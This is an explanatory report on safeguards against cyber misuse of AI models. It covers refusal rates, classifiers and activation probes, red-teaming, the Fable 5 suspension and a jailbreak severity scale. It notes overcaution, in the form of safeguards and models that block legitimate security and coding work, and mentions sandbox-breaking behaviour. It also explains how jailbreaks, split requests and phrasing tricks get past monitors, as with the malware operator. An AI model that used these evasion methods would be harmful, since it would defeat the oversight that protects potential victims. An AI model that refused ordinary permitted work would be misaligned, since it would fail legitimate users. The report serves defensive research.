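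The paper is mainly about prompt injection, in which an outsider hides instructions in material that another person's agent reads. In cyber misuse, the attacker is the user, and a model that resists prompt injection may not resist this kind of attack. GPT-5.6 was OpenAI's most resistant model to prompt injection when the paper came out, but GPT-5.6 Sol did poorly against the company's cyber jailbreaks. For Astra, OpenAI also strengthened the training against cyber jailbreaks.

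### How often current models refuse

OpenAI measures the result on a fixed set of cyber jailbreaks. Attacker models, GPT-Red among them, wrote the prompts with the aim of jailbreaking earlier GPT models. The test covers the model alone, without the classifiers that surround it in the product, so it isolates the effect of training. OpenAI reported these results:

| Model | Cyber jailbreaks refused | 95% confidence interval |
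|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 57.0% | 51.9–62.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 53.9–64.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 79.8% | 75.4–83.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 87.5% | 83.8–90.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.5% | 88.4–94.4% |

Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be chance, but it probably overstates the progress. The attacker models designed their prompts to beat the older generation, so it was bound to do badly. For the same reason, Sol's 59% does not mean that it helped with four in ten malicious requests in ordinary use.

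A model might also do well because it has seen similar attacks in training. To check for this, OpenAI took half of the test prompts from an attacker model that it had not used to produce training data. Given its overall score, Astra would have refused about 83% of those prompts even if all its failures had been among them.

A model can also have a high refusal rate because it refuses more requests of every kind, including legitimate ones. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the three GPT-6 models, scored higher on this test than the more capable GPT-6 Sol, and OpenAI warns that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect this tendency. The refusal rate is informative only alongside a measure of how often the same model refuses legitimate requests.

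When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that the model had complied with none of an outside partner's harmful requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences, even when the partner added one of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. This result is not comparable with Astra's 91.5%, because Fable was tested with its safeguards in place, including classifiers that hand flagged requests to a weaker model. The test therefore doesn't measure how often Fable itself would have refused. Each request was also a single message, and developers have had the most opportunity to prepare for publicly known jailbreaks.

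Refusals don't improve automatically from one model to the next. OpenAI found that jailbreak resistance had declined in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which it released in November, and adjusted their refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the models' safety documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that this partly fixed the problem.

A report by outside testers at SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), describes an early variant that, with its biological classifiers off, rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. Earlier models had not behaved this way. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request on the test. The variants with full safeguards had refused throughout, so the other layers had compensated for the missing refusals. The same could happen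 in cybersecurity, where a developer that tested only the complete product might never notice that one layer had failed.

### What a refusal rate leaves out

An attacker can try again after a refusal. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra, the chance of at least one success would be 59% after ten attempts and 89% after 25. This calculation is a simplification, because the 91.5% is a share of a fixed set of prompts. Astra may refuse some requests however often a user repeats them and answer others nearly every time.

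Attackers also learn from their failures. Wallace and colleagues gave two attackers the same number of tries at getting a model to ignore its developer's instructions. One made each attempt independently, while the other could see the results of earlier attempts and revise. The second succeeded more often, and its advantage grew with the number of tries. The test did not cover hacking requests, but a patient criminal also revises after failed attempts.

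OpenAI has a stricter test for this, in which an automated attacker talks with the model and adapts its tactics to the answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. Astra did better than earlier models, and the attackers it faced were quite unlike those in its training. Anthropic gave an automated attacker 400 turns to work on a short offensive task and let it start over or go back whenever the system blocked it. Fable 5 with its safeguards resisted these attacks better than Anthropic's earlier public models. Most of the tasks were simple, some no harder than encrypting files on another machine. Anthropic had not seen a jailbreak succeed on more complex and realistic tasks.

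The percentage of prompts a model refuses does not measure how much an attacker gains from one success, which depends on the attack. A single answer may be enough for someone who needs one exploit. Someone who wants an agent to carry out a whole intrusion needs the model to keep complying for hours, and it could refuse at any step. Repeated attempts also leave evidence in the developer's records, which the percentage does not reflect either.

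### What the model cannot know

A hired security tester and a thief can send the model exactly the same message, so the developer can only train it to respond the same way to everyone who sends it. The best response depends on how many senders are attackers and how bad it would be to help an attacker or refuse a legitimate user, as in the earlier calculation. To treat the tester and the thief differently, the developer needs other information, such as an identity check or the account's history.

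The model also normally can't see what the same person asked last week from another account. A user can exploit this by dividing a harmful project into harmless-looking parts, which OpenAI expects people to spread across sessions, accounts, products and tools. The parts often are harmless on their own. For example, backup programs and data thieves both find documents on a computer, compress them and send them to another machine. A stricter policy on single requests is a poor remedy, because a model that refused to help with each of those steps would refuse many ordinary programming tasks.

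Splitting a malicious project into innocent-looking requests takes skill. The user has to know which parts they need, put them together and debug the result. Refusals therefore hold back beginners more than experts. An AI agent that takes on the whole job has access to more of the plan, and so has more reason to refuse. But an attacker could also use a less restricted model to draw up the plan and send only the innocent-looking pieces to a stronger one.

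### The Russian-speaking malware developers

In 2025, OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose use followed this pattern. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), a Russian-speaking operator used several accounts to develop malware that could steal passwords and control victims' computers remotely. The accounts appeared to belong to criminal groups, since OpenAI saw their users posting evidence of the work in a Telegram channel for such groups.

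ChatGPT refused direct requests for malicious programs, including exploits and a keylogger, which secretly records what a victim types. The operator mostly asked instead for components that each had possible legitimate uses, and probably assembled them into malware elsewhere. Some requests required deep knowledge of Windows and long rounds of debugging, while others were routine, such as generating passwords in bulk. The operator returned to the same code across conversations, which OpenAI took as a sign of continuing development rather than someone just testing the model.

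The refusals worked as OpenAI intended, but the operator still got useful code. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given the group any ability it could not have got from public sources. That is somewhat reassuring, but uplift also includes time saved, and a developer who gets working code and help with errors on demand may well finish sooner. OpenAI also could not check what happened outside its own service, so this case doesn't show whether the malware worked or whom it harmed.

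The case is also more than a year old, and models have since become much better at programming, so an innocent-looking request can now cover a larger part of a project. Stronger refusals like Astra's help against jailbreaks but do little about requests the policy allows. OpenAI disabled the accounts and shared technical traces of the activity with other companies, neither of which depends on the model detecting a bad request.

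### When the developer releases the weights

Users can remove the refusals from an open-weight model, and the developer can't recall copies once the weights are out. The developer should therefore judge the risk before release, using a helpful-only version, meaning one that isn't trained to refuse. Refusals are still worth training into the released model, because they stop casual misuse and protect companies that build the unmodified model into their products.

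Once a determined attacker has a model's weights, the only protection that remains is the model's inability to help. Developers find it hard to limit a model's cyberattack abilities without harming the product, because a model needs much the same understanding of code to write a good program, repair a flaw or exploit one.

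## Classifiers and probes that screen requests and answers

A safety classifier screens requests and answers separately from the model, so it can stop a harmful request that the model would have answered. The developer can make the classifier stricter or replace it without retraining the model.

### What a classifier reads

Most classifiers are language models, usually smaller than the one they guard. Developers train them on harmful and harmless exchanges to estimate how likely new text is to be harmful. Anthropic calls its version a constitutional classifier because its synthetic training examples follow a "constitution", a written set of rules about what to block and allow.

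A simple arrangement uses one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two weaknesses in Anthropic's version. Attackers could hide a request in harmless material so that the prompt classifier missed it, or get the model to phrase its answer so that it looked harmless to the answer classifier, which had not seen the prompt. Such tricks often make the model less useful. Two of them cut a model's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% in one case and 32% in the other, but the gap between those two results suggests that attackers could find tricks that reduce accuracy less.

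The team replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and the answer together. It scores the prompt first, then keeps scoring the exchange while the model writes. Human testers found 13 serious gaps in the old system over 695,000 queries and two in the new one over 226,000. The new system's rate was about half the old one's, although two gaps are too few for a precise comparison. The new classifier cost about 50% more to run. These tests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not hacking.

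When a chatbot is used for hacking, the exchange may consist of hours of commands and their results. Anthropic therefore weighted the classifier's training data towards long agent tasks for Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, according to its *System Card* (2026).

### From a score to a decision

The developer sets a threshold, and the system acts on any exchange that scores above it. It can block the request and show the user a notice instead of an answer, or it can hand the request to a weaker model. If the score crosses the threshold while the model is writing, the system can stop the answer, but the user keeps the text that has already appeared.

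The mildest option is to let the answer through and flag the conversation for review. This doesn't protect the victim of that request, but it avoids interrupting innocent users. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a check of this kind at Anthropic. After each answer, Claude receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. It reports whether the request may be harmful, what the harm would be, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should look. The check takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation.

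On Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless conversations. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both miss. According to Zhang and colleagues, however, self-assessment has uncovered large-scale cases of misuse since June that other methods overlooked.

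A lower threshold raises recall, the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches. It also raises the false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that it flags. The developer has to decide how many errors of one kind to accept to avoid the other.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) measured error rates for Google's models on several sets of requests and picked the threshold with the lowest weighted average. The weights were 50 for false positives on ordinary requests, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false positives on harmless security questions. One extra percentage point of false positives on ordinary requests therefore counted as much as ten extra points of missed attacks, or 25 of false positives on harmless security questions.

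The heavy weight on ordinary requests makes sense because attacks are very rare. The weight on security questions is light because the team considers occasional mistakes there acceptable. A threshold chosen this way protects most users from interruptions but interrupts security workers more often.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even an accurate classifier mostly flags innocent people when few users are malicious. As an invented example, suppose that 100 out of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious, and that a classifier flags 95% of the malicious sessions and 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 95 malicious sessions and 9,999 harmless ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be right.

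Reducing false positives would help much more than raising recall, since even 100% recall would add only five correct flags. At a false positive rate of 0.05%, the classifier would flag about 500 harmless sessions, and 16% of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 harmless sessions.

The harm from these errors depends on what happens after a flag. A fallback to a weaker model may give an innocent user a slightly worse answer, while an account ban could make them lose their work. A developer can therefore use a low threshold for fallbacks but needs more evidence before it closes an account. Interruptions also cause problems, especially for agents that work for hours. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

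### How an activation probe works

Running a second language model on every exchange is expensive, and can double the cost of the service if that model is about as capable as the first. An activation probe is much cheaper because it reuses work the first model has already done. While a model processes text, it represents each token (a short piece of text, often part of a word) as long lists of numbers called activations. The probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the words.

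The simplest kind, a linear probe, calculates

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one point in the text, w is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and then adds b. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns this total, z, into an estimated probability of harm, p. A total of 0 gives 50%, and a total of 3 gives 95%.

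Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of one mid-sized open-weight model uses about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters, which is small for a language model, uses about eight billion operations per token, or about 20,000 times as many.

A probe that runs while the model writes can easily stop a harmless answer, since one unusual word may produce a high score. Cunningham and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging the scores over 16 tokens during training and using a similar running average in operation, so that only sustained evidence of harm triggers the probe.

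Training is also difficult because each label covers a whole exchange. A harmful exchange may open with several harmless paragraphs, which ordinary training would teach the probe to treat as suspicious. The team therefore gave most weight in training to the points where the probe's estimates of harm were highest. The probe could then give a harmless opening a low score and raise its estimate when the harmful part began.

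### Why the probe comes before the classifier

Anthropic's final design in the paper combines a probe with a classifier. The probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the classifier, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 trained for the purpose. The system then combines the two scores, weighting the probe's at 55% and the classifier's at 45%. The probe can be made oversensitive because it cannot block anything alone.

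An earlier version used a small language model for the first stage. This model processed all traffic and accounted for about 77% of the total computation, while only about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. Using a probe instead removes almost all of the first stage's computation. The final system used about a fortieth of the computation needed to run the exchange classifier on all traffic.

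Cunningham and colleagues ran this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from 1 December 2025, without letting it affect users. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of requests. That figure includes correct flags, so at most one request in 2,000 was wrongly flagged. In about 1,700 hours of attempts to break the system, testers found one serious gap.

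The combination also catches more than either part alone. The probe and the classifier agreed less about attacks than two text classifiers did, so one was more likely to catch what the other missed. However, the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often, which is another reason not to let it block by itself.

OpenAI, whose system also puts a fast check before a slower one, added classifiers that read activations when it released GPT-5.6.

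### Google's probes for cyber misuse

The low error rates for weapons requests may not hold for hacking requests. Kramár and colleagues chose cyber misuse for their tests because harmful prompts closely resemble common defensive requests and even ordinary programming. They trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and compared them with a Gemini model prompted to classify the same requests. All of these classifiers read only the user's input, not the model's answer.

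The results below are for a basic linear probe that averages its scores over the whole prompt, the probe the team selected for further tests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier.

| Test | Basic probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests wrongly flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions wrongly flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attack requests missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
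| Attack requests in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn malicious missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error across all tests | 6.2% | 2.6% | 2.0% |

The basic probe failed on very long prompts because it relied on an average, and one harmful request among hundreds of thousands of tokens of harmless code hardly changes the average. The selected probe instead scores stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest score. It learned to handle long prompts from short training examples, which avoided training directly on long prompts at 22 times the cost.

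The selected probe did nearly as well overall as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but both had serious weaknesses. They wrongly flagged harmless security questions far more often than ordinary coding requests, as expected from the weights. They also missed many conversations that gradually became malicious. Someone who plans an intrusion over several messages would therefore be more likely to get past either one than someone who asks for everything at once.

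Google combines a probe with a language model by using two thresholds. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is below the lower threshold and flags it if the score is above the upper one. The language model decides only the cases in between. In Anthropic's design, by contrast, the probe can't flag anything without the classifier. When Google's team sent about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer errors than the probe or the language model alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

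The work helped Google put probes for cyber misuse into its Gemini products. But Kramár and colleagues say their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. They also suspect that mislabelled test examples made the classifiers look worse than they were.

### Claude Fable 5's safety margin and fallback

Fable 5, a public product Anthropic launched in June 2026, combines these parts. According to SC Media, the first stage screens the model's activations for signs of misuse and the second uses a classifier. Anthropic trained the classifiers on exchanges that broke its cyber rules and on automatically generated attacks.

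The "safety margin" described earlier depends on where Anthropic sets the threshold. The classifier scores requests on a scale from clearly harmless to clearly harmful. If the classifier were perfect, Anthropic could set the threshold exactly where the requests it wants to block begin. In practice, some harmful requests score too low, so Anthropic moves the threshold towards the harmless end to catch more of them.

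Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the margin also offers some protection against jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak may let through a request that would normally fall inside the margin, but such a request is very unlikely to be dangerous. The attacker would need a stronger jailbreak to get the help that Anthropic most wants to block. A wide margin protects less against a jailbreak that makes a clearly harmful request look completely innocent.

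When the classifiers flagged a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user received a notice. At launch, Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure includes flags for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers, so the share for cybersecurity was smaller. Still, 5% of a million sessions is 50,000. If attackers are even roughly as rare as in the invented example above, nearly all of the flagged sessions belonged to innocent users.

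The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that fallback rates varied widely between standard tests of AI models and reached 100% on one, ProgramBench. Independent testers could not easily tell whether they were measuring Fable or the weaker model. A company whose work mostly triggers the classifiers could likewise pay for Fable but usually get the weaker model.

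The fallback gives honest users an answer from Opus 4.8, which is usually better than a refusal, and is meant to deny attackers the advantage of the stronger model. When Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive tasks with blocking instead of the fallback, the model made no progress, but the tests included no attempts to get around the safeguards. The fallback does not stop people who can manage with a weaker model, such as the attackers described in Anthropic's 2026 threat report.

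### What later versions of Fable changed

The wide margin was a temporary measure, and Anthropic has been trying to narrow it. A developer can reduce false positives by raising the threshold, but the classifier then misses more harmful requests. Alternatively, the developer can train a classifier that better distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or change the rules about what it should block.

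The first change, a classifier that Anthropic added in July after a report from Amazon, flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier, which had blocked almost everything on the subject at launch. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out harmless uses, asked experts for comments, produced new training examples from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. It then checked that the new version still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

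Fable 5.1 brought similar changes to cybersecurity. It lets all users search source code for any flaw, whereas on Fable 5 Anthropic tried to block searches for the hardest ones. Anthropic still blocks searches in compiled programs, the form in which software runs on a computer. Defenders usually have the source code of their own software, while attackers often have only the compiled version. The block will also stop some honest researchers who study other companies' products.

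Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 wrongly blocked significantly less defensive work than Fable 5 did at launch, but more than Opus 5, a less capable model with a narrower margin. On most interfaces, flagged requests still went to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 already handled flagged biology requests from Fable 5. Because the classifiers triggered consistently in tests of hacking ability, Anthropic concluded that Fable 5.1 gave the public no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 did.

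Fable 5.2 followed in November. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that it blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests and that Anthropic considers its safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The drop probably helps honest users, who make up nearly all of those blocked, but it isn't evidence of how well the safeguards stop attackers. In the invented example of a million sessions, a classifier that stopped catching any malicious sessions would produce only 1% fewer flags. Separate tests with harmful requests are therefore needed to support the claim that the safeguards are as strong as before.

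### When the model and the classifier miss the same requests

Those tests can mislead too if they count every harmful request equally. A classifier adds nothing when it catches a request that the model would have refused anyway. The useful measure is how many harmful requests the classifier catches that the model would otherwise have answered.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model answers 10% of harmful requests. If the classifier misses 10% of those, 1% of all harmful requests get through both layers. If it misses 60% of them, 6% get through. A standard test of the classifier's overall recall can hide this difference. If the first classifier also misses 10% of the requests that the model refuses, its overall recall is 90%. If the second catches 95% of the refused requests, its overall recall is 89.5%, even though six times as many harmful requests succeed.

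*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that the second case is realistic. The study used 647 harmful requests from three public collections, each in three wordings with the same aim. Karne sent each version to Google's open-weight model Gemma-4-31B eight times and counted it as answered if the model complied at least once. Seven monitors then scored the requests, of which four were text classifiers and three read the model's activations. Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

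All seven caught a smaller share of the requests the model answered than of those it refused. The table shows the results for the wording the model answered most often.

| Monitors | Recall on refused requests | Recall on answered requests |
|---|---|---|
| Four text classifiers | 26–63% | 4–55% |
| Three activation monitors | 66–71% | 21–24% |

Of the requests the model answered, the best monitor missed 45% and the worst missed 96%, so the 60% in the example is within the range. Karne attributes the problem to wording. Both the model and the monitors responded to a request's phrasing as well as its content, and the same phrasing could cause both to fail.

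Combining monitors did not help in Karne's test of 344 requests that the model refused in one wording and answered in another. The best single monitor let 153 of them through. All seven together let 184 through, because each monitor needed a stricter threshold for raising a flag to keep the combined false positive rate at 1%.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic that a probe and a classifier work better together. But they trained and tested both on one subject, while Karne used general-purpose monitors on many kinds of harm. Two layers can make different mistakes on some attacks and still both miss others. Karne's requests were also single messages in English, and none of the monitors was a system that Anthropic or OpenAI uses in its products, so the exact rates may not apply to those products. A developer could check by reporting recall separately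 for the harmful requests that its own model answers.

Training helped more than stacking monitors. Karne retrained one of the text classifiers, Qwen3Guard, on 450 of the harmful requests in all three wordings. On 105 other requests that the model answered, recall rose from 24% to 98%. But the classifier now treated one style of wording as a sign of harm and wrongly flagged 16% of harmless requests written that way. When Karne added harmless requests in the same three wordings to the training data, the false-positive rate for that style fell to about 1%, and recall was still 89%.

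Retraining also made the classifier flag more harmless requests that contained an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a running program. The share flagged rose from 0.4% to 9%. Further training on harmless requests with such words, together with a penalty for changing the classifier's original scores on harmless text, lowered it to about 5%. That would still be a high rate for security workers, who routinely use words like "attack" and "exploit".

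## Red-teaming, and how the severity of a jailbreak is judged

A fixed set of test requests reveals little about how well safeguards hold up against someone who keeps changing tactics. Developers therefore attack their own safeguards and invite others to do the same, a practice called red-teaming. Red-teamers look for jailbreaks, ways of prompting a model into giving help that its safeguards should block.

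### How a round of testing works

The developer first chooses tasks that the safeguards should prevent. For Fable 5, Anthropic wrote realistic tasks, including exploiting software flaws, creating ransomware and breaking into a target system. It picked tasks that two weaker models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, could usually complete, so if testers couldn't get Fable to complete one, the likely reason was the safeguards rather than the model's lack of skill.

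Employees, automated attackers, contracted security firms and government institutes then try to get the model to do the tasks. Many developers also run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for the failures they find. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak that got past an earlier model's safeguards against helping with weapons. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one depends on the details of one request. Under Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted participants get free access to the company's most advanced model with its current classifiers, so they attack the same system the public uses.

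When testers report a jailbreak, the developer checks whether it worked. In September 2026, for example, the security firm Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks of Fable 5.1. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that in one, the model had only identified and fixed a flaw, which its rules allow.

The developer then grades the failure, fixes it and retries the old attack. Anthropic's fixes include adding new attacks to its classifiers' training data. Retesting matters because a change may only slow an attacker down. Trajectory Labs had developed one jailbreak against an early version of Fable 5's safeguards. Adapting it to the launch version took five days, but the adapted jailbreak worked.

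### The tests before Fable 5's launch

Anthropic reported these results when it released Fable 5 in June 2026:

| Attacker | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty hunters | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak, two jailbreaks for single tasks |
| Private bounty hunters | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
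| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one jailbreak, about five more seeking a universal one | A working exploit for the Firefox browser, some simpler tasks, no universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

When Fable launched, SecurityWeek reported that contestants had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. But they spent those hours on Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic had given it the same classifier as Fable and a probe trained on the same data, but each probe is specific to one model, so the two systems could not be identical. The contestants who attacked Fable had to pass a verification check and had little time, so they made few attempts.

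The 1,000 hours are Anthropic's estimate and work out at about 36 seconds per attempt. Contestants could write the model's standing instructions and get help from other models, as long as the tested model did the main intellectual work. However, they had no API access, so they couldn't run highly automated attacks. They also couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block, whereas a criminal with an API key could do both.

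Anthropic's automated attacker, which could backtrack, got Opus 4.7 to complete 73% of the tasks and Opus 4.8 to complete 57%, both with their normal safeguards. It got Fable to complete 5%. This is the best evidence that the new safeguards were stronger, because the same attacker worked on the same kind of task against each model. However, the attacker was a version of Opus 4.7 without the usual refusals, and a more capable model or a skilled person might have done better.

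### What government testers found

The UK's AISI, helped by cybersecurity experts, attacked the final version of Fable 5's safeguards with manual and automated methods. Within a few hours it had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, the jailbreak sometimes got an agent through several steps of an attack. AISI could not yet make the agent carry out long tasks reliably, and was still working on this when Anthropic released the model.

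AISI had done better against OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, when it found a universal jailbreak within six hours, according to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. AISI warned that the time it spent on Fable could not be fairly compared with its time on other models, because it had needed to adapt its methods to long agent tasks. The difference therefore does not show that Fable's safeguards were much stronger.

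Less is known about how long the safeguards on OpenAI's later models would withstand attacks. The refusal rates that OpenAI published for GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra leave out the classifiers, and AISI ran its December test of Astra with the cyber safeguards off.

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after a change in June. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders can't compare this verdict with AISI's findings without knowing the hours spent, the tasks and the success rates.

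### How one bypass took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June 2026. A few Project Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Soon afterwards, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed in online posts to have bypassed Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the posts didn't prove a real jailbreak, according to VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*.

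A report by Amazon researchers had much larger consequences. They had found a way to get Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The report reached the US government, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) describes these calls. It also quotes a source familiar with Anthropic who said the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had received no earlier warning of a national security threat.

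On the evening of Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. CNAS notes that the government had never used these powers to restrict an AI model.

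Two weeks of negotiations followed. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" and of Anthropic's commitment to work with the government on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

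By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure applies to one known technique, and a variation on it might succeed more often. Fable passes the blocked requests to Opus 4.8, which was able to find the same flaws when Anthropic tested it. The new classifier therefore blocked little that attackers couldn't already get, and it interrupted ordinary programming more often.

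### Was the suspension justified?

The government has given few reasons in public. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came without details of the security concern. The administration described a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner". RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) reported that the White House was worried about China's access to Mythos 5. Fortune reported that an Anthropic spokesperson denied that officials had raised this with the company and pointed out that Anthropic forbids use of its products from within China.

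A worry about foreign access would at least explain why the order banned access by nationality. Anyone who got past all of Fable's safeguards would have the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic reserved for vetted organisations. But such a ban would not have stopped an American criminal from using the same jailbreak.

Anthropic argued that the bypass had exposed no unusual capability. It gave the same work to other models, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable had found. Every model it tested could also write the one demonstration exploit, including Haiku 4.5, a small, much weaker model. Anthropic said that if every developer had to recall a product over a narrow jailbreak, essentially none could release new models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

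These comparisons show that Amazon's examples gave attackers little help. They are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked, which may have worried officials more. Anthropic says the technique revealed no abilities unique to Mythos, but the company had a strong interest in that conclusion.

Outside critics found fault with both sides. Cybersecurity researchers signed an open letter calling the order dangerous, according to SentiSense's *US Bans Fable 5 Release Due to Alleged National Security Concerns*. CNAS criticised the government for having no settled procedure. It recommended that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive jailbreak reports, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try them on other companies' models before the government chooses a response. Under that procedure, officials would have checked Anthropic's main argument before acting. CNAS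 also says that the order came after Anthropic failed to fix the jailbreak immediately and disable access.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Much of the dispute was about how serious the bypass was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure that. After Fable's return, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

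- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have, including other AI models. The top score is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and attack types the technique works on. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores zero.
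- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to get from the technique to a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

The assessors add up the scores to get one of five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples of the highest and lowest levels. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack gets CJS-4, and help with a database attack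 that common tutorials already explain gets CJS-0.

Assessors may use their judgment to raise the severity level but never to lower it. They might raise it if the developer has no quick fix, the jailbreak becomes more dangerous when combined with another, or a single output is severe enough by itself. This rule prevents a company from explaining away a high score, but the score for capability gain also depends on judgment, and the company could set it low from the start.

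Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging program used by a huge number of Java applications. It let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021 and got it to find the flaw before anyone else knew about it. Anthropic assumes no other tool could have found it, so the capability gain is large. But a technique that worked only on Log4Shell would score zero for breadth, so the total could understate the danger. The assessors could then raise the level, because the draft mentions new critical flaws in widely used software as a reason to do so.

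Now suppose a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell today. The output is the same, but the flaw is public and every vulnerability scanner detects it. The capability gain is zero, so the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to use or find.

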